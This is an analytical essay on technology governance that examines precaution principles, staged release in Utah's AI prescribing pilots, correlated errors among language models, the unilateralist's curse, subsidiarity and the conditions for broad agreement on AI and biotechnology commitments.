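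All four rules allow OpenAI to shelve its own model, so they differ mostly in what the company had to do earlier. An accelerationist would not require it to run the tests. Max More's principle puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction, so a company that skipped the tests would face a weaker case for delay than one that ran them and published a failure, which gives companies a reason not to test. A supporter of strong precaution would demand proof of safety, which no developer of general-purpose AI can currently give, so the rule would keep every such model off the market. Technoprogressives would require testing in proportion to the danger. This seems the most sensible of the four answers, but it works only if somebody specifies how much testing is enough, and Wood has not.

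### The Collingridge dilemma

Around 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty in controlling technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

When American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, for example, some scientists warned that the exhaust might poison the public, but they could not prove it. By the time researchers had good evidence of the harm, engines and refineries worldwide depended on lead. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

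*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else, because it is hard to foresee the risks until many people are using a system. One response is anticipatory governance, in which governments routinely study possible futures and watch for early signs of trouble while they can still act. Wood's call for published predictions has the same purpose. But when leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, a better forecast would have been less useful than a way to stop selling it once the evidence arrived. Collingridge put less faith in forecasting than in keeping technologies easy to change, which is close to Wood's preference for reversible steps.

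Staged release partly resolves the dilemma, since regulators get some real evidence while only 100 or 500 people depend on the product. It works less well for effects that appear only at scale; for example, a study of 500 patients cannot show what happens to dermatology clinics when most people with acne stop visiting them.

A plan to reverse course also has to remain feasible as a technology spreads. Utah's rules require doctors to go back to reviewing every prescription from the app after a serious failure. If the app handled 50,000 prescriptions a month and each review took three minutes, full review would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time doctors. Reviewing a 10% sample would take fewer than two. Unless the company kept the other doctors available, the state would have to choose between cutting off patients and leaving the app unsupervised. Utah could require larger companies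 to show, before they expand, that they could staff a return to full review.

Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy over two rounds in 2024. The specialists broadly agreed that whether AI law survives technological change will depend more on how well authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. Ojanen and colleagues think this challenges the importance EU policymakers attach to regulatory "sandboxes", which let companies try products under supervision and adjusted rules, as in Utah. Very few of the specialists came from industry, and the panel's opinions are not evidence of what works. Still, the finding fits the arithmetic above, because a sandbox with good rules is of little use if the authority cannot afford to enforce them.

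### Deciding without probabilities

Regulators often don't need a precise value for p, which nobody knows for a new technology. With the moderate harm and the other numbers from the first example, staging beats immediate release whenever p is above 1.25% and beats a ban whenever p is below 45%. Two experts who put the risk at 2% and 40% should therefore both recommend staging.

This doesn't work for harm that nobody can correct. Experts who disagree about p may then reach opposite conclusions about release, as in the cases Gardiner had in mind. Someone has to bear the burden of proof, and Wood puts more of it on the developer as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

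He also warns against treating a tiny calculated probability as strong evidence that the risk is tiny. Engineers might calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. If there is a 1% chance that they have made a serious error, and the true risk in that case is 1%, the overall risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times their estimate. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in a paper on particle accelerators, which some critics had feared might destroy the Earth.

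The argument could make anything look dangerous, because any calculation might be wrong, but it is more persuasive for technologies with no track record. If someone found an error in the safety calculations for a bridge design that engineers had used for a century, the existing bridges would still be good evidence that the design was safe. With a new kind of AI system, the calculation may be nearly the only evidence of safety.

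Caution is harder to apply when inaction could also be catastrophic. An engineered virus that spreads a vaccine might mutate, but millions of people could die if it is not released during a deadly pandemic. Wood's requirement to compare every realistic alternative, including delay and inaction, avoids Sunstein's charge of paralysis because it does not treat refusal as safe. But it does not determine which option is better when both risks are unknown. Developing another option, such as an ordinary vaccine that does not spread, may help more than estimating the risks.

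### When delay costs lives

Andreessen's complaint that slow progress kills people applies to staged release too. A drug that saves 10,000 lives a year would save 5,000 fewer if staging kept it from patients for six months. If p is 5% and correction would prevent 80% of the harm, the delay is justified only if the drug could otherwise kill more than 125,000 people. Few drugs could kill that many before doctors noticed, so six months of staging would usually be a mistake.

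Technoprogressives can accept this result because Wood's rules require decision-makers to weigh what people lose through inaction. This calculation supports quick release where the benefits are large and the possible harms limited, and it does not justify a general preference for waiting. Staging also does not have to delay the benefits for everyone. Utah's first 100 patients received treatment immediately, and regulators can start with those who have most to gain.

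Utah's pilots respond to a real problem with access to care. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary on the Doctronic pilot, accepts that many patients struggle to reach or pay for a doctor. Nolla charges as little as $4.99 a month. Waiting for a renewal of a blood-pressure drug can be dangerous, so the argument for speed is stronger for Doctronic's service than for acne cream. The argument for checking that the AI notices when a drug has become unsafe is stronger too.

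The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had to weigh early access to drugs against stronger evidence that they work. In 1992, after campaigns by people with HIV, it began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the makers completed further trials. Many patients got effective drugs years sooner. The agency also approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but the maker resisted withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval until 2023. Early access is much easier to defend if the regulator can quickly withdraw approval when later trials show that a drug does not work.

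### Who does the correcting

The c in the model depends on whether people notice the harm and are willing to act while some of it can still be prevented. In the first example, suppose that monitoring reveals the harm nine times out of ten, while all of it is still preventable. If the regulator acts on half the warnings, c is 0.45 and staging is worth 62.5. If it acts on one warning in five, c is 0.18 and staging is worth 49, slightly less than immediate release. Stages that no one will enforce are worse than none, because people wait longer and get very little protection in return.

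In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Two officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They described the board's role as advisory and reserved the state's "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot.

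The refusal was reasonable on safety grounds, since a doctor was still approving each patient's treatment. But the arrangement is less reassuring as a way to correct mistakes, because the people who know most about medicine could only advise, while the AI office, which can act, has a legal duty to promote innovation as well as protect the public. The board's members also have a conflict of interest, because AI prescribing competes with doctors. One compromise would be to let the board pause a pilot for a month, after which the state would have to hold a public hearing and explain its decision.

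The state has since made some corrections. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could move to lighter review. It now needs 250 within each group of drugs, so good results with common drugs can no longer qualify a rarely prescribed group. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not say whether the board's complaint led to these changes, but a working group from the board now meets with the office regularly.

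Other institutions that might correct a mistake are holding back. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so the pilots may still raise questions under federal law. Utah requires the companies to carry insurance and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether a company would be responsible for its AI's mistakes as a doctor is for their own.

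OpenAI answered to even fewer outsiders over GPT-6.1. It set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, apparently against its short-term commercial interest. That is to its credit, but Wood's commitments call for correction through accountable institutions because the next company, or the same company under more pressure, might decide differently. The American government had shown in June that it could take models off the market, but it did so without a published standard. Without one, officials could remove a model for any reason, including to punish a company that supported the other party.

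Any institution that corrects others will sometimes need correcting itself, and so will any supervisor placed above it. Wood therefore proposes several independent bodies that can challenge one another, backed by courts and elections. This makes it less likely that everyone will ignore a danger, but it also gives opponents of useful technologies more places to block them.

Automatic rules make stopping a technology less dependent on anyone's willingness to act. Under Utah's rules, the company must report a severe adverse event to state regulators within 24 hours, and the event triggers an immediate pause in unsupervised prescribing. The pause lasts until officials decide to lift it, so they don't need the courage to order one. The rules rely on the company to report these events, so the state also needs auditors who can look for any it leaves out.

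## When diversity makes a society safer

What Wood calls institutional diversity includes having several bodies that can check one another. In his lists on dw2, he also defends a different kind of diversity, the freedom of people and communities to pursue their own ideas of a good life. A society can have either kind without the other. A country with fifty religions might run every hospital on the same software, while a strict religious order might have three accountants check its books separately.

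The main argument for respecting different ideas of a good life is fairness. Well-informed people disagree about religion, family, work and how long they want to live, and a government that enforced one answer would treat everyone else's judgement as worth less. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people learn which ways of living are good partly by watching others try them. Wood makes a similar point about the future, when people may want lives that nobody now expects. One person can take every longevity therapy while a neighbour refuses them all, and neither has to show that their choice makes society safer.

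Wood would protect a way of life only if it respects other people's equal standing and agency, a condition that is hard to judge inside a close community. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling protected an unusual way of life but left the children less able to choose a different one. In July Wood acknowledged that pluralism can conflict with protecting vulnerable groups but did not say which should take priority.

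Wood wants societies to keep several institutions, technical designs and centres of expertise so that an error in one does not spread to the rest, and he accepts that this causes some inefficiency and disagreement. Institutional diversity is only a means to that end. If three laboratories always made the same mistakes, nobody would have a reason to pay for three. Its value therefore depends on whether institutions fail in different ways, which people can measure.

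### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards against releasing a dangerous organism, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as a power cut. The power cut happens 1% of the time and disables all three. The rest of the time, each safeguard fails on its own with a probability of about 9.1%, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

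0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1%.

Each safeguard is as reliable as before, but the laboratory is about eleven times as likely to lose all of them. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from a single cause a common-mode failure. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators that were supposed to back one another up.

Adding safeguards does little to prevent failures that share a cause. Ten independent safeguards would all fail one time in ten billion, but ten that depended on the same power supply would all fail at least 1% of the time. Fixing the power supply would help far more than adding seven safeguards. The problem is easy to miss because, in this example, the correlation between any two safeguards' failures is only about 0.09, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. Wood cites the 2008 financial crisis, in which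 hidden links between institutions turned separate losses into a general collapse.

Diversity increases the risk when one failure is enough to cause the harm. If three laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, compared with 10% for one. The table shows the chance of disaster under different assumptions.

| Disaster happens if | Failures are independent | A tenth of failures have a shared cause | All three always fail together |
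|---|---|---|---|
| all three fail | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| at least two fail | 2.8% | 3.3% | 10% |
| any one fails | 27.1% | 25.6% | 10% |

Diversity makes a society safer when several institutions have to fail before anyone is hurt, as when a second inspector checks a laboratory. It makes a society less safe when one failure is enough, as when a second laboratory keeps the same dangerous virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now officially hold the virus.

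A new AI company adds a group of experts who might find faults in other companies' models, but it also adds another place where a dangerous model could escape.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

AI models increasingly check one another's work, so it matters whether they make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts how Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look best to each user and still leave society worse off. Two employers might each find a hiring program more accurate than their own judgement. But if both use it, an applicant it misjudges loses both chances, and the overall result can be worse than if each employer had relied on its own less accurate judgement.

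Using models from different companies would solve this only if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models that erred independently would probably match more than 33% of the time. More worryingly, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

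Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any careful employer would have turned down, so shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

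*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

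Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes on the same kinds of task. The estimate treats people as interchangeable, and people disagree about many of the items, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes a minority opinion. Still, it is a good reason to keep some human experts on a panel even when the models are individually more accurate.

Multiple-choice tests can hide failures that all models share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. But on 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed the same 10. If enough models guess from a short list, one of them will usually be right by luck. Governments rarely get a list of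 options that includes the right answer, so the open-ended results are more relevant to them.

Choosing a checking model from a different company may also help less than choosing a more accurate one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 models, using simple classifiers that read true-or-false verdicts from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

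Their formula explains why. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose the error rate, p, is 25%. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 13.0% to 11.1%. Lowering p to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An auditor can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The method misses the more dangerous cases, in which both models' answers are consistent but wrong in the same way.

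Using several systems can make a society safer even when their failures are only partly independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million test cases and found 429 cases in which at least two failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. But when they grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions, and clearer instructions might fix those better than more programs would.

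*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain when it tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

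More capable models may make the problem worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak ones from the same company. But the effect seems to vary with the task. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), AI help makes programmers' code look more alike without necessarily making their ideas more alike, especially when they have a reason to be original.

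A regulator therefore learns little from counting a hospital's AI suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models themselves behave and checking the results against actual failures. The hospital could give all its models the same difficult cases and count how often they all get the same case wrong.

### The case against many independent developers

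If one developer can cause a catastrophe alone, adding developers raises the risk even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and disagree about whether to publish. Suppose several groups know about the discovery and each estimates the value of publishing, with some random error. If publication would do harm, most groups will probably realise it, but the discovery will still become public if the most optimistic group decides to publish.

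In their numerical example, the true value of acting is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each group has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it should act. With four groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

A real example is Thomas Austin, who in 1859 imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, but one person was enough, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

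In 2019 Bostrom considered what would happen if a future technology made mass destruction cheap and easy. If a million people could each devastate civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that somebody would do it that year would be about 63%. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that technology will eventually reach a level at which devastation is almost certain unless the world is governed very differently. He thought preventing the devastation would require much stronger policing and global governance, which could mean constant surveillance. Nobody knows whether such a technology is possible, so the hypothesis is a good reason to watch for one but only a weak reason to build the surveillance now.

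### The danger of a single controller

One response is to let only a single body develop the most dangerous technologies, as Treder proposed for molecular manufacturing. But a sole controller could become impossible to remove. In his September list, Wood asks people to avoid such lock-in and sets an "exceptionally high burden of proof" for any arrangement that would be extremely difficult to escape.

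As a rough estimate from the earlier figures, replacing three developers with one reduces the risk of catastrophe from 27.1% to 10%. Suppose the single developer also has a probability q of becoming a permanent tyranny, which would be just as bad as a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.9 × (1 − q), compared with 72.9% for three developers, so one developer is the worse choice if q is above 19%. This assumes that none of the three would ever dominate the others, which is optimistic. A single developer's chance of causing a catastrophe might also differ from 10%, since it would have no rivals to race against but also none to point out its mistakes.

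Independent actors also do valuable things that a single authority would have refused. If three investors each have a 10% chance of supporting a strange but excellent idea, the idea has a 27.1% chance of finding a backer, compared with 10% if there were only one investor. More than twenty companies turned down Chester Carlson's photocopying process before a research institute agreed to develop it in 1944.

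An online forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes this argument with examples such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have improved history. Examples like Tubman and Semmelweis strongly support acting alone when other people can undo a mistake, but they are much less reassuring about viruses, which nobody can take back once they are released.

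People can judge independently without each being free to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, as one option, a majority vote among everyone able to act. If three groups each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project, a majority will wrongly approve it only 2.8% of the time. This is safer than letting each group decide for itself or leaving the decision to one of them.

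American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines.

A vote still needs some means of enforcement to stop a group that intends to go ahead regardless. It is also less useful if every voter relies on AI models that make the same mistakes. Requiring unanimity would block too many good projects. If three groups each independently reject a good project 10% of the time, and any of them can veto it, they will block it 27.1% of the time. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have this kind of veto.

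### Subsidiarity and its limits

Wood proposes subsidiarity as a compromise. Under this principle, decisions are made close to the people they affect, unless the harm could cross borders or threaten a whole system. The European Union has formally applied a version of it since the 1990s.

Utah's acne app is a good candidate for local control. If the pilot goes wrong, the harm falls mostly on patients in Utah, and other states can learn from it. A gene drive, by contrast, passes an altered gene to nearly all of an animal's offspring and can spread through a wild population. Mosquitoes carrying one would cross borders, so the neighbours of the country releasing them should have a say.

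But somebody has to decide which harms cross borders, and nearly everything has some effect elsewhere. In 1942 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. A central government that reasons this way can take over almost any local decision. Local governments, however, have an incentive to overlook damage that falls on people elsewhere.

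Sometimes nobody knows that a harm will cross borders. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, and each country could treat them as its own affair until chemists warned in 1974 that they might destroy the ozone layer. Countries agreed in 1987 to limit them. If a technology could do irreversible damage much faster, countries that waited for evidence of harm abroad would act too late.

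Subsidiarity also requires a higher-level authority, which may not exist for global risks. Bostrom and colleagues point out that leaving such decisions to national law only moves the unilateralist's curse from individuals to nations. If each of 20 countries has an independent 5% chance of wrongly permitting a dangerous release, the chance that at least one permits it is 64%. In his July post on dw2, Wood accepted that subsidiarity can conflict with preventing global catastrophes, but his only suggestion for resolving the conflict was to review it with an open mind.

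Harm that stays local can be serious too. Southern US states enforced racial segregation for decades and defended it as a matter for each state, until federal courts and laws ended it. Letting communities differ can reduce their members' freedom to live differently, so subsidiarity needs a minimum set of individual rights that no local majority can remove.

Local decisions do not guarantee diversity. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Each organisation had chosen the software for itself, and each choice may have been sensible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* raises the same concern about AI coding suggestions that are harmless individually but risky when huge numbers of people accept them. A national regulator could track how many hospitals depend on one supplier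 and require each of them to have a backup that doesn't depend on that supplier, while letting the hospitals choose their software.

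## What agreement among people who disagree would require

Communities that disagree about acne apps can each decide for themselves, but one community's decision about a gene drive or a very powerful AI system may affect everyone else. Wood wrote his commitments partly for such cases. In his July post on dw2, he looks for a core set that people of different cultures, politics and beliefs might adopt "near universally". They would need only to agree on an initial set of principles, which they could endorse for different reasons, without first settling every ethical controversy.

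Wood admits that this may seem hopelessly naive, because the easiest way to get everyone to sign is to write something vague. "Be fair to everyone" does not settle whose idea of fairness to use, and "Trust the science" does not help when scientists disagree. He thinks his own principles could have "real teeth".

The length of Wood's list is another obstacle. Suppose 95% of people accept each of the 30 commitments in the September version, and that objections to one commitment are unrelated to objections to another. Then 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% would accept all of them, compared with 77% for a list of five. Objections tend to cluster in the same people, so the real figure would be higher, and Wood welcomes collaborators who don't agree with every detail. But he does not say which commitments someone must accept to be inside the zone.

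### Agreement without shared reasons

John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how a free society could be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same political principles, each for reasons from their own outlook. A utilitarian might support freedom of religion because persecution causes misery. The Catholic Church, which had long opposed religious freedom as a general right, endorsed it in 1965, partly because it held that faith has to be free.

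Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which he called a *modus vivendi*. The parties to a truce keep it because neither can win, so it may end when one of them grows stronger. Henry IV of France granted toleration to Protestants in 1598, after decades of civil war. Louis XIV, who had much less to fear from them, revoked it in 1685.

The distinction matters for AI because whoever leads in it could become much more powerful. A company that accepts inspections only because a regulator can punish it has agreed to a truce, and it may stop cooperating once it no longer fears the regulator.

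Rawls wrote about citizens of a constitutional democracy who were willing to offer one another fair terms. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he proposed a shorter list of human rights for relations between countries, which some undemocratic societies could also accept. Wood wants a long list to win support almost everywhere, so he asks more of the theory than Rawls did.

Sunstein, the critic of strong precaution, described a less demanding kind of agreement in 1995. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people agree on how to decide a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind the decision. Two judges with opposite views of free speech, for example, might agree that a certain protester may march. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstraction such as equality but disagree about what follows from it.

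Wood's list is mostly abstract in this way. Almost anyone can accept that caution should rise with the danger and still disagree about whether to release a particular AI model. Starting with cases might be easier. For example, supporters of strong precaution and supporters of Max More's proactionary principle could both agree to have two doctors check an app's first 100 prescriptions. But people most need a principle for technology that nobody has seen yet, and agreement on old cases is a poor guide to that.

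The best-known example of agreement without shared reasons is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1947 UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions what human rights were based on. One of them, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, told a story about a UNESCO meeting where someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain concluded that people who cannot agree on a theory can still agree on practical rules.

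The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Eight countries abstained, including the Soviet Union, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, whose delegate objected to the right to change one's religion. The declaration was not legally binding, and governments took until 1966 to turn it into treaties. They wrote two, partly because they disagreed about whether rights to things like health care belonged with rights such as free speech. The treaties came into force in 1976, twenty-eight years after the declaration. Broad wording was a useful start, but Wood thinks governments have far less time than that to prepare for advanced AI.

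### Requirements for a working agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked much faster. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It had five features that an agreement on AI or biotechnology would also need.

The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s, so anybody with the figures could tell whether a country had complied. Sixteen AI companies made a promise that was also easy to check in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Several clearly missed the deadline. Nobody could tell so easily whether a company had broken Wood's commitment to proportionate caution, because he does not say how much caution is enough.

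The parties also had their own reasons to comply, which made the agreement less fragile than one that each party keeps only because the others do. Some governments feared skin cancer, the chemical company DuPont expected to sell substitutes, and from 1990 poorer countries received money to cover the cost of switching.

The members set up a procedure for countries that fell behind. Any wording leaves some cases open, so people who disagree need to accept in advance who will decide them. The World Trade Organization could rule on Europe's delays over GM crops without getting Europeans and Americans to agree about GM food. But since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases, because the United States has blocked appointments. Wood calls for hearings, published reasons and a right of appeal, but does not say who would hear the appeals.

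The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between countries that joined and countries that did not. An example shows why agreements use such penalties. Suppose ten AI companies can each spend 3 units on safety, and each company's spending is worth 1 unit to each of the ten. If all of them spend, each gains 10 − 3 = 7 units. But a company that stops spending saves 3 units and loses only 1, so it ends up 2 units better off whatever the others do. A fine of more than 2 units would make stopping worse than spending. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the fine has to be more than 4 units.

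Finally, the members could revise the rules. They can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the result binds every member, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. This let them speed up the cuts as the science improved, without letting a majority impose anything it liked. Wood also wants his own commitments to stay open to revision, but if an AI treaty were easy to tighten, powerful members could easily loosen it too.

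The comparison makes Wood's project look somewhat more achievable than it is, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were in development. The most capable AI has no equally profitable substitute.

### Four commitments and their opponents

In his September post on dw2, Wood wants religious people to endorse his list of 30 commitments for their own reasons, but he introduces it by arguing that religion is "no longer credible" as an indisputable authority on ethics. He also wants every ethical principle to be open to correction. A devout Muslim or Christian might accept most of the commitments and still refuse to sign a document that treats God's commands as revisable. Rawls would have left out the argument about religion, since the commitments don't depend on it.

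#### Continued life

Wood would protect people from involuntary death as far as reasonably achievable. In September he added that people should not treat death as ethically neutral or desirable merely because it has always been unavoidable. The Catholic catechism calls life and health precious gifts, but denies that the life of the body is "an absolute value" and lets patients refuse burdensome treatment. A Catholic could probably accept Wood's commitment, because it applies only to those who want to live. A libertarian could accept a right not to be killed, but not the claim on other people's money for longevity drugs that a socialist would want.

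Accelerationists strongly endorse the commitment to continued life and use it to argue against caution. In his February post about mouse experiments, Wood reports often hearing a version of Andreessen's argument about delay, in which each day without superintelligent AI means about 100,000 more deaths from aging. That is about 0.45% of the world's population a year. If the AI would immediately end all of those deaths, a year of extra safety work would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.45 percentage points to save lives on balance. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and thinks the year would remove a tenth of it should therefore wait, while someone who puts it at 1% and expects the same proportional reduction should hurry, even if both accept this commitment.

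Wood replies that this is a false choice, because existing AI and biotechnology could defeat aging without superintelligence. If he is right, the two of them would have much less to disagree about, but no one has yet shown that aging can be defeated this way.

#### Shared gains

Everybody can agree that the benefits of technology should spread widely, which is a reason to distrust the wording. Pope John Paul II wrote in 1987 that private property is under a "social mortgage", meaning that owners have duties to everyone else. Hayek, whom accelerationists admire, accepted a guaranteed minimum income. Andreessen thinks markets already deliver most of the gains to consumers. Each could sign Wood's sentence, but they would have very different policies in mind.

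Some opponents would reject it outright. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". From the other side, Karl Marx complained in 1875 that German socialists made too much fuss about distribution, because how a society shares out goods depends on who owns the means of producing them. Wood's proposals for public stakes in AI companies partly meet Marx's objection, which takes them further from Nozick's position.

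The commitment would rule out some policies if it required, for example, that any longevity drug developed with public money be on sale at cost within ten years. Many libertarians and drug companies would refuse to sign, but those who did sign would have agreed on a specific policy.

#### Possible AI minds

Wood asks for "appropriate moral consideration" for any being that can suffer, taking into account both the evidence and the harm of wrongly denying that the being matters. He does not demand equal rights for AI. In *Antiqua et nova*, a 2025 note on AI, the Vatican rejected the comparison between AI and human intelligence. It held that human intelligence belongs to a whole embodied person and that AI is a product of human intelligence, not another form of it. Utah, which lets an app prescribe acne cream, passed a law in 2024 against granting legal personhood to AI.

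Many people also worry that if an AI system had rights, its owner could invoke them to avoid taxes or a shutdown order. And if moral consideration grew in proportion to the expected number of beings able to suffer, a company could increase its AI's claims on everyone else by buying more computers. A million copies of a system with a 1% chance of being able to suffer would count as 10,000 such beings on average.

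A possible compromise appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a draft for a meeting of campaigners in New Orleans that January. It rules out legal personhood for AI and says developers should not design systems that would deserve it. People who disagree about whether a machine could have a mind might agree not to build one that probably does. The founders of e/acc would refuse, since they have no particular allegiance to biological life. The compromise also does not say what to do if scientists find that an existing system can suffer.

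#### Human authority over AI

The same New Orleans draft calls human control "non-negotiable" and requires an off-switch for powerful systems, which is very close to Wood's commitment. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Few people besides some accelerationists openly want AI systems to be in charge.

The disagreement is over which humans should be in charge. Socialists distrust company owners, and libertarians distrust the state. Wood partly anticipates this by saying human control is not enough if the people in control are unaccountable. But people who accept his principle could still disagree about whether a president should be able to take AI models off the market, as happened in June.

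### When the commitments conflict

Wood lists five pairs of commitments that can conflict. Two involve respect for different ways of life and local decision-making. In the other three, personal agency can conflict with preventing catastrophe, and dissent with protection from disinformation. Testing predictions before acting can also conflict with reforming institutions before they weaken.

The conflict between agency and catastrophe is the hardest. Suppose 100 million people use an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon, and ten of them want to make one. A monitoring program flags nine of those ten, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. Investigators would have to look into the private conversations of roughly 11,000 innocent people for each real suspect. That may be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but Wood's list includes no way to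 compare a loss of privacy with a small chance of disaster.

Explaining the decision, as Wood asks, would make bad reasoning easier to spot, but it would not reconcile people who accept all the commitments and rank them differently.

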